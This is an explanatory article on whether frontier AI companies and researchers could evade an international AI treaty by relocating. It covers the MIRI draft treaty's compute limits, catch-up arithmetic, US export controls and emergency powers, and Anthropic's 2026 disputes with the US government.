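# Relocation of AI companies and researchers beyond the reach of an international AI agreement

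## What leaving an international AI agreement would involve

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Such a treaty would bind the states that joined it (its parties) and, through their laws, the companies and people on their territory. It would not bind non-parties, so a developer could try to continue the restricted work in one of them. Relocation here means that a frontier laboratory (an organisation able to train models at or near the highest capability of the day), or some of its staff, leaves its home state and continues that work in a host state outside the agreement.

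Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity where the rules are lightest while keeping its benefits elsewhere. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that continues elsewhere because of the restriction. Some treaties survive leakage. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea built them after joining. An AI agreement might survive very little leakage, depending on what its makers fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that one superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone wherever it arose. The paper estimates that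 a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Relocated laboratories could shorten that period by bringing a leading country's experience to a lagging one.

### Two kinds of agreement

An agreement can limit what anyone may build, or it can allow only one joint project to do frontier work.

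Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would run a single, highly secure facility, the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced models. Its member states would share the benefits. Everywhere else, a moratorium would apply to training runs above a set size, for which they suggested 10^24 FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in the run). Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs and would withhold AI chips from states that had not signed. The consortium's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them, and non-compete clauses to keep them from similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to this.

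Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a looser joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects later, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The two kinds of agreement can also be combined. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals against the risk of human extinction, pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on compute (the specialised chips that AI models require and the calculations done on them), so that the consortium could do its research without racing anyone.

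A ceiling seems to give developers a stronger motive to leave than a joint project does, although this is reasoning from incentives and nobody has data on it. A joint project gives researchers somewhere lawful to do frontier work, if it will hire them, and a laboratory that left would face a well-funded rival whose models might keep improving. Under a ceiling, researchers have no lawful way to do that work, and some people may lose their jobs, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A ceiling also holds back the parties' own models, so a modest laboratory abroad could overtake them.

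### The draft treaty as an example

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would limit the size of AI training runs. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its initial Executive Council, and a technical body under them would run inspections. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report the run beforehand and give the technical body access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, though the technical body may grant exceptions for things like medical technology.

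That limit is low enough to make the main business of every frontier laboratory illegal in its home country. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. For these older models, they add a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Developers have published the weights of many of them (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with a copy can run them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could prohibit citizens of member countries from training them further on a large scale.

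Inspectors cannot measure from outside how many FLOP a training run uses, so the draft also controls chips. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, which the draft uses as its unit) must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend. The limit of 16 follows from the draft's training thresholds. Working at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the upper threshold of 10^24 in two years.

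The arithmetic holds only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, sixteen chips could reach in about twelve weeks a level of capability that would previously have taken them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

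The research ban makes relocation a different problem from that of a factory moving to escape a pollution rule. A laboratory in a non-party that published a more efficient training method would weaken the chip rule inside the parties too, even if it never trained a large model itself, because anyone with sixteen chips could download the paper and use the method. The draft provides for leavers and non-parties with a do-not-assist rule, export controls and, ultimately, force.

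### Three routes out

A laboratory could move as a company, setting up its headquarters, legal seat and research in the host state and trying to bring its staff, investors and property with it. People usually have this kind of move in mind when they talk of companies fleeing regulation, and it is the most conspicuous way to leave.

A company could also stay where it is and place the forbidden work abroad. A subsidiary in a non-party might run the training, or the parent might rent chips there and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues anticipate a case in which a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and their draft would make each state responsible for its own part. Renting across borders is already common enough for governments to restrict it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to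 certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules cover data centres outside China in which Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules are meant to keep chips from a rival, but a developer under a treaty could rent chips abroad in the same way. This would help only if the chips were in a non-party, because the draft puts all large clusters on the parties' territory under inspection.

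Finally, individual researchers could resign, move to the host state, and found or join a laboratory there. Their old employer may have no part in the move and may even have shut down. This route is the hardest of the three for a home state to anticipate, because people change jobs and countries for many reasons.

### What has to move

Each route requires some mixture of chips, people, money and intellectual property.

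The number of *chips* needed depends on what the leavers want to do. Passing the treaty's limit would take few. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days and GPT-4's total in about eight months. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost some $31 million. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre of 10,000 such chips, but say it is unclear whether they could find one of 1,000. Keeping up with where the frontier would have been without a treaty would take far more chips. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest run possible by 2030 would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, the demand of a city of a million people. An operation of that size could not be hidden. A departing company also could not lawfully ship its old cluster out, because the draft requires 14 days'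 notice and the technical body's approval for every transfer of AI chips, with a presumption of refusal for non-parties. A host that already had chips could act fairly fast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take twelve.

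People matter because much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and can't be fully written down. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to the research they would restrict. The money needed depends on the number of chips. A rich individual could afford a training run just over the limit, but Belfield expected frontier runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any start-up could afford.

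*Intellectual property* covers code, training data, records of past experiments and, most importantly, model weights. Weights are files that can be copied across a border quickly, and export-control law determines whether doing so is legal. Evidence from 2024 makes it doubtful that a company could stop an employee from taking a copy. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which it could probably thwart criminal syndicates or insiders. An emigrant who stole nothing could still start from the published weights of older models, and the cap on reworking them would not apply in a non-party.

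| Route | Chips | People | Money | Intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | A large new stock in the host state | Most of the research staff | Investors and customers who will stay with a company in breach of the treaty | Weights, code and data, transferred openly |
| Placing work abroad | Rented, or bought by a subsidiary | Few, since staff can work remotely | Payments from the parent company | Copies of weights and code on foreign machines |
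| Individuals emigrating | Whatever the host or a new backer can supply | A core group with recent experience | New backers, perhaps the host state | Know-how and published weights, or stolen ones |

A home state that monitors only company headquarters would miss the cases in two of the table's three rows. All three rows involve chips, which is why so many proposals start with them. These proposals are weakest against a laboratory that needs only a thousand chips.

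### Where things stand in late November 2026

No binding agreement of either kind exists, and the two states that matter most are not negotiating one. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Silva (2026), in *Superintelligence Accord*, describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge, so a developer who dislikes it does not need to leave the country to avoid it.

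The United States and China are discussing AI, but none of the steps described here limits what a company may train. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from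 the talks contains this.

Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. At a summit in Barbados that closed on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to work out a common framework for AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* points out that this appeal is not an agreement and that there is no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

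The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, in Miami in mid-December. Expectations should be low, because the US planned to press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*), and Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead wants to use his country's own G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

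No binding international AI agreement exists, so no laboratory has left one, and all evidence on relocation is indirect. It comes from how scientists, programmers and banks responded when states restricted other activities, what existing law allows states to do to people who leave, and what is known about the chips and skills a new laboratory would need.

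## The view that relocation would defeat an agreement

People who expect relocation to defeat an AI agreement argue that few researchers can advance the frontier, and that those few are rich and used to changing employers and countries. On this view, the researchers need only one state that will let them work. That state would have fewer chips than the parties to the agreement combined, but training methods keep improving, so the same chips can train more capable models every year. Eventually the parties would see a laboratory outside the agreement selling better products or coming close to superintelligence, and they would abandon their own restrictions to keep up.

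Most published sources make only part of this argument. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that if the United States accepts limits on its AI industry, rival states will use the opening to "either catch up or potentially even race ahead", and that states whose security is at stake "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments". It does not discuss companies that move. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a country with fewer. But he is writing about ordinary regulation, and his remedy is for countries to recognise each other's safety standards. The fullest statement of the argument is in an essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty and set out the objection in order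 to rebut it.

### Why a few emigrants might be enough

The MIRI team agrees that few people can advance frontier AI, and that even a few of them moving to non-parties would help the programmes there disproportionately. Contracts would not prevent this. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information, but researchers who change jobs take their tacit knowledge with them. Abiri also cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. This is weak evidence for relocation, because most job changes do not cross a border and hardly any involve work that is a crime in the worker's old country. Wealth doesn't settle the matter either, because a researcher rich enough to move to a country with no AI industry is also rich enough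 to retire.

The claim that one permissive state is enough to defeat an agreement is stronger, if superintelligence is as dangerous as the agreement's makers think. When a state stays out of a climate treaty, the members' emissions cuts still help, but one superintelligence built outside an AI agreement could undo the benefit of every party's restraint. The MIRI team adds that partial membership also lets careless developers take the lead, because they carry on while careful ones stop.

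As for the falling need for compute, Abiri reports that the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million in that year to $450,000 in 2022, or about 70% a year. This is close to the threefold annual fall in computation that Scher and colleagues cite, although costs can also fall because chips get cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with a training run that cost about $6 million, on export-restricted chips, when American competitors were spending roughly $100 million. (Abiri adds that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.)

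In both cases, though, the later developer only matched a level that someone else had already reached. A laboratory in the lead has to find new methods itself, which requires experiments that use chips. The MIRI team accepts that better algorithms developed outside the agreement could, at the extreme, eliminate the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to develop them.

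The parties might then abandon the agreement for commercial or military reasons. Firms outside the agreement avoid the cost of compliance and can undercut firms inside it, which gives those inside a reason to lobby their governments against taking part. Monitoring outsiders also costs money, which burdens small states most. The military danger is greatest if a state believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. Other states that have their own chips and doubt that sabotage would work may then join the race. They would probably break the agreement rather than withdraw, because MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters.

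Governments already hear this kind of argument against much milder rules. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect it from US state laws, partly because China might benefit if American companies had to comply with them (Fortune, 2025). Abiri thinks this reasoning fails because technical leads do not last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A government that drops its safety rules to gain a lead may therefore keep it only for months. This is a good argument against racing, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants an agreement that some countries have not joined. If followers can close most of a gap while the leader is still advancing, a relocated laboratory could presumably do the same once the leader has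 stopped.

### How states compete over rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold have a more general theory that treats regulation as a game in which companies and governments respond to each other's choices. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, companies choose between complying and evading. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce its rules more strictly, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can then withdraw from the market. They are more likely to comply when evasion would leave them worse off than compliance, or when they fear that evasion will bring stricter rules.

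Countries also compete for AI companies, investment and strategic advantage, and companies play governments off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues think this can end in four ways. Countries may keep their separate rules and accept some arbitrage, or they may harmonise them. The rules of one large market may spread to the rest of the world. Or each country may insist so firmly on its own rules that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

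Countries' rules tend to converge on weaker standards when companies can easily move their operations and governments badly want the investment. Lancieri and colleagues cite President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several safety and transparency requirements and which companies could read as an invitation to move to the United States. They also warn of regulatory capture, where rules come to reflect what companies want. They think the worst kind of harmonisation would be one where companies persuade every government not to regulate them.

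A company may apply the strictest market's rule everywhere if that market is too valuable to leave and making several versions of a product is expensive. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI Act will have the same effect soon, because Meta and Apple responded to legal uncertainty by delaying or withholding AI products in Europe. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also concludes that the Act's influence abroad fits the theory poorly.

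The journal version of the theory, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), adds that governments and companies must trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, which could lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. An AI agreement without universal membership would be such a club.

A rule on chargers applies to the product, which an inspector can check in a shop, whereas a limit on training applies to how the product was made. An illegally trained model runs like any other. The parties' markets would therefore give a relocated developer a reason to comply only if the parties refused its products and it needed the sales. A laboratory backed by a government or a billionaire might do without customers for years.

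In 2025 the United States was the large country offering light rules, and it also had the chips, the investors and most of the leading laboratories. A coalition that included it would remove the most attractive destination for relocation, leaving developers to choose among permissive places with far fewer of these resources.

The theory predicts the direction of these pressures but not their size, so any estimate of how much leakage a given limit would cause is still a guess. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models the choices of AI users, developers and regulators mathematically, leaves the relocation of companies and competition between regulatory blocs to future research.

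### Threats to leave

Companies' statements that they might leave may be weak evidence that they would. In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply but that "if we can't, we'll cease operating", as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. He worried that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would add safety requirements. But on the same tour he was looking for a place to open a European research and engineering office, according to Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe*.

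European politicians did not give way in public. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the drafting of the Act in the European Parliament, said he didn't expect it to be diluted soon, according to Daily Sabah. His colleague Kim van Sparrentak said they would not be "blackmailed by American companies". The Decoder (2023) argued that OpenAI had never planned to leave the European market to Google. Altman wrote two days after his own remark that the company had "no plans to leave", as DW reported, and the EU later passed the Act.

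The California case ended in a written agreement. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving the state if it obstructed the company's conversion into a for-profit business. Resistance to the conversion threatened a $19 billion funding deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and Bisnow noted that the company had leased about 800,000 square feet of offices. Altman then assured the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would stay and expand, which helped get the restructuring approved, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report.

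OpenAI and California signed a memorandum on 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025) that keeps the company's headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move the headquarters out of California. OpenAI could therefore offer staying in the state as a concession, and these were the only commitments about location that California got in return for dropping its objection.

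In Europe OpenAI threatened to stop selling, and in California the talk was of moving to another American state, so in neither case did it threaten to take its research out of the United States. Two other statements come closer to such a threat. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the large AI companies, claims that OpenAI threatened to relocate its business if the US government did not support it enough, citing a Politico report of December 2024. According to Just Security, Anthropic warned in 2025 that developers might move model training to authoritarian countries if the United States failed to supply cheap and reliable power. Anthropic was asking for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027.

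In each of these cases the company wanted something from the government concerned. A threat to leave is easy to make and can work even if the company has no intention of going, so such threats are poor evidence that frontier companies would leave. They are not much better as evidence that the companies would stay. The EU's draft would have made OpenAI's business more expensive, while a ceiling like MIRI's would make most of that business illegal, and nobody has tested how a frontier company reacts to that.

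### An illustration of catching up

How soon a relocated laboratory could overtake the parties to an agreement depends heavily on its speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the parties freeze at today's frontier and the laboratory starts 12 months behind it, measured at the leading developers' pace before the agreement. At half that pace, the laboratory would catch up in 24 months and then pass the parties. At a quarter of that pace, it would need 48 months to catch up.

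If the parties also keep moving, the laboratory gains on them only by the difference between the two speeds. The time it needs is

*T = L / (s − m)*

where *L* is the initial lag, *s* the laboratory's pace and *m* the parties' pace, both as fractions of the former pace.

| Parties' pace | Laboratory at half the former pace | Laboratory at a quarter of the former pace |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 24 months | 48 months |
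| One tenth | 30 months | 80 months |
| One quarter | 48 months | Never; it stays 12 months behind |
| One half | Never; it stays 12 months behind | Never; it falls further behind |

If the parties freeze development, a relocated laboratory that keeps making any progress will eventually overtake them, although at a twentieth of the former pace this would take 20 years. To overtake parties that have only slowed down, the laboratory has to progress faster than they do. The argument from relocation is therefore stronger against a ceiling than against a joint project that keeps improving its models. However, slower development still brings the parties closer to whatever they fear. At a quarter of the former pace, they would make as much progress in four years as they previously made in one.

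The date of overtaking depends on the lag and the pace, and the pace is harder to estimate. Published weights and recent experience limit how far behind an emigrant would start. The pace depends on chips, staff and new methods, and could be almost anything between zero and the former rate. It would probably vary over time. The laboratory could copy known methods quickly until it reached the frozen frontier, and would then have to slow down. Its chips would also wear out, as the MIRI team points out, and the coalition would try to stop it from replacing them. But the laboratory might speed up if its models could do much of the research.

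A relocated laboratory could also overtake the parties and still be years away from the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. Suppose the danger lies 24 months of progress beyond today's frontier. Without an agreement, the leading developers would reach it in two years. The relocated laboratory has 36 months of progress to cover, which would take it six years at half their pace and twelve at a quarter. An outsider would still take the lead, but the agreement would give the world four or ten more years to work on making such systems safe.

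Those who think relocation would defeat an agreement can answer that the parties would not keep to it for so long after a rival had passed them. But even if the parties abandoned the agreement on the day they were passed and returned to their former pace, they would reach the danger point 24 months later, in the fourth or sixth year. That is still two or four years later than without an agreement, unless better chips and methods developed in the meantime let them go faster than before.

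## The view that frontier companies cannot leave

A relocated laboratory can catch up only if it gets usable resources out of its home state. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that an American company would not manage this, because the president already has the power to stop the move and would probably use it.

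The post describes a hypothetical company that wants to be free of the US government altogether. Renting chips from American cloud providers would not work, because the government could order the providers to stop. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, and it could not do so secretly, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers do get AI chips across borders, but often in batches of a few thousand, and a frontier company would need to move millions. Any bank, shipping firm or cloud provider that helped would face the same penalties as the company.

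The company might instead abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, although Redwood found no good estimate of where each frontier company's compute is. Replacement chips would be hard to buy, because the US government can threaten to cut chip manufacturers off from American equipment and software. The company would also lose its American investors and every bank that wants to do business in the United States, so it might struggle even to pay salaries.

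Redwood relies on two bodies of American law. Both give the president roughly the powers it describes, but neither stops a company automatically.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology, including AI chips. Redwood correctly says that a company carrying its own chips abroad would be exporting them even if it sold none of them. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include the "sending or taking of an item out of the United States, in any manner".

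Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, however, exports need a licence only if the regulations specifically require one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on model weights. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It kept the older requirements, which cover shipments to China, to most of the Middle East, and to companies anywhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In June 2026 it confirmed that it still enforces a 2023 licence requirement for countries under an American arms embargo, according to ST&R's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. None of these requirements seems to stop a company from shipping its own chips to Canada or France. Redwood's statement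 that moving the intellectual property would be illegal is true of model weights only once the government has issued an order.

Such an order can come quickly. BIS can tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Congress does not have to approve them, and the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the usual public consultation on new rules and from ordinary judicial review. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4821*, the president must notify two congressional committees and give reasons before changing the regulations, but the committees have no veto.

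Anthropic received a letter of this kind on 12 June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later without having explained them, Zafar reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

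The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model over the internet never receives its weights or code, and that BIS had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The letter also cited a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet applied to all foreigners. These weaknesses matter less for relocation, because the letter also covered sending or taking the models out of the United States. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights, since they are the technology itself. For almost three weeks, because of a single government letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to move its best models abroad.

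Controls on weights apply to foreign employees working inside the United States, and Rozenshtein warns that they would make it very difficult for American companies to secure foreign talent. An order meant to keep a company in the country could therefore lead some of its researchers to leave.

### Emergency powers

Redwood expects the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers money as well as goods, to freeze a departing company's funds, equipment and model weights. Under U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property he blocks. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report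 to it afterwards, but he doesn't need its approval. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The foreign interest would be easy to find, because a company cannot set up abroad without renting buildings, buying electricity and paying people there. The foreign threat is harder to establish, because an American company that wants to leave is at first a domestic problem. Redwood replies that the foreign-threat clause has been read broadly in the past, and that frontier AI outside American control would probably qualify. An agreement would strengthen the government's case, since a host state that invited banned research would itself be a foreign source of danger. Redwood also argues that the recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs would not apply here, because tariffs are taxes and an asset freeze is a prohibition. That is plausible, but no court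 has yet applied the distinction to a departing AI company.

The Act also contains exemptions that Redwood does not discuss. The president cannot use it to stop ordinary travel, so it would not keep staff in the country. He also cannot use it to stop exports of "information or informational materials" in any format, unless certain other laws already control them. It is unsettled whether model weights count as informational materials. A lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026 argued that Fable does, according to Harvard Law Review. If the courts accepted that argument for weights, the government would have to rely on export controls to keep them in the country.

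Redwood also claims that keeping a company in the country is much easier than nationalising it. This fits well with the text of IEEPA, which allows the president to confiscate property only from foreign parties, and only during hostilities or after an attack. The president would need Congress to authorise the takeover of an American company.

### Compute and capital

In March 2026, Anton Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a frontier company might be unable to leave without ruining itself, even if the government did nothing to stop it. At the time, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had prompted talk of moving the company to Europe.

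Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Leicht thought the Europeans who hoped to attract Anthropic were wrongly treating it as a software company whose engineers could work as well in Paris as in San Francisco. He describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute".

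According to Leicht, Amazon was bringing about a million of its Trainium2 chips online for Anthropic through one project, Rainier, on a 2.2-gigawatt campus. Anthropic had further capacity through Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal. All the public AI computers of EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, contained roughly 57,000 accelerators (chips suited to AI work). Neither chip count is confirmed. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets chips still being installed against machines already running, ignores differences in speed between types of chip, and leaves out Europe's commercial data centres. But even if an Amazon chip did only half the work of a European accelerator, Anthropic would still have almost nine times as much computing power from this one project as EuroHPC has in all its public AI computers.

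Europe could not have closed the gap quickly either. The most ambitious private project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer in France, had only reached a memorandum of understanding, and Leicht expected the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" to open in 2028 at the earliest. He doubted that Anthropic could keep using American chips from abroad in the meantime, because Washington could use export controls to restrict remote access. The legal basis for this was less certain than he suggested, because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. Rules that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November restrict remote access to some advanced chips, so Leicht's doubts look better founded now than they did in March.

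A frontier company also needs more capital than Europe could readily provide. Leicht argued that Anthropic wanted to be the first large AI company to go public, and that moving would mean reassuring its investors and accepting a later, weaker listing in a place like London. The sums have since grown, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and some investors thought its share sale could value it at $2 trillion, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease*.

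Anthropic stayed and went to court. It stayed even after the export order in June, when Austria urged the EU to explore hosting it (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California called one of the Pentagon's two designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

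This is the closest thing to a real test of relocation so far, and the result matched Leicht's prediction, but the test was mild. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the designation did not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole. The company lost some customers by staying, but it could go on training models and selling them to everyone else. Under a ceiling like MIRI's, a company that stayed would have to give up frontier training altogether.

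### What changes under an agreement

Leicht and Redwood both ask whether a company could leave and remain competitive with rivals that still have American chips and money. Under a ceiling, those rivals would have to stop at the limit, so a company that left would need less compute to pass them. The ceiling would also make the company's American data centres worth less to it, since it could no longer lawfully use them for large training runs.

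If the 57,000 European accelerators in Leicht's figures were all as fast as an H100 and ran at half their theoretical speed, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours and the total used to train GPT-4 in about four days. Many of them are probably slower, and no host would hand over its whole scientific computing programme, but a tenth of that capacity would still reach GPT-4's total in about six weeks. Europe could therefore have hosted a training run that the treaty would prohibit, even though it could not have kept Anthropic level with OpenAI in 2026.

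If the agreement creates a joint project instead, the original argument keeps more of its force, because the project would go on advancing.

An agreement also changes the government's motives. Redwood's evidence of political will mostly shows that the US government wants to lead in AI. The White House's 2025 action plan calls AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the government has bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. A government that had agreed to a ceiling would have given up part of that aim. It would still have a strong reason to stop a laboratory from leaving, because the laboratory could recreate the danger that led the government to sign, and the other parties would have grounds to accuse the government of cheating.

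A government that regretted signing, however, might be glad to see one of its companies continue in a friendly country, where the work could serve as insurance against the agreement's collapse. It could allow this without breaking its own laws, simply by failing to act, because exports are legal unless the government restricts them and IEEPA has no effect until the president declares an emergency. An agreement that relied on these powers would therefore have to oblige each party to use them, for example by requiring licences for all large exports of chips and weights.

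The US government's record on chip sales is a reason to take seriously the possibility that it would let AI companies leave. One reader of Redwood's post asked how its confidence squared with the government's willingness to let Nvidia sell chips to China. The author accepted this as weak evidence that the administration would be permissive, but saw important differences. Chip sales leave the profits and jobs in the United States, and the government can stop them later if AI becomes more important strategically. Bringing back a company that had already left would be much harder.

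Redwood's argument also covers only the United States. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to leave would have to get past Chinese controls, which the post does not discuss.

### Leaving slowly

The legal powers work best against a sudden departure, which everyone would notice. A company could spend years expanding its foreign offices and data centres, and only later move its most important work there. Redwood expects that this would also provoke a substantial government backlash, and that the company would still find it very hard to stop relying on American banks and cloud providers.

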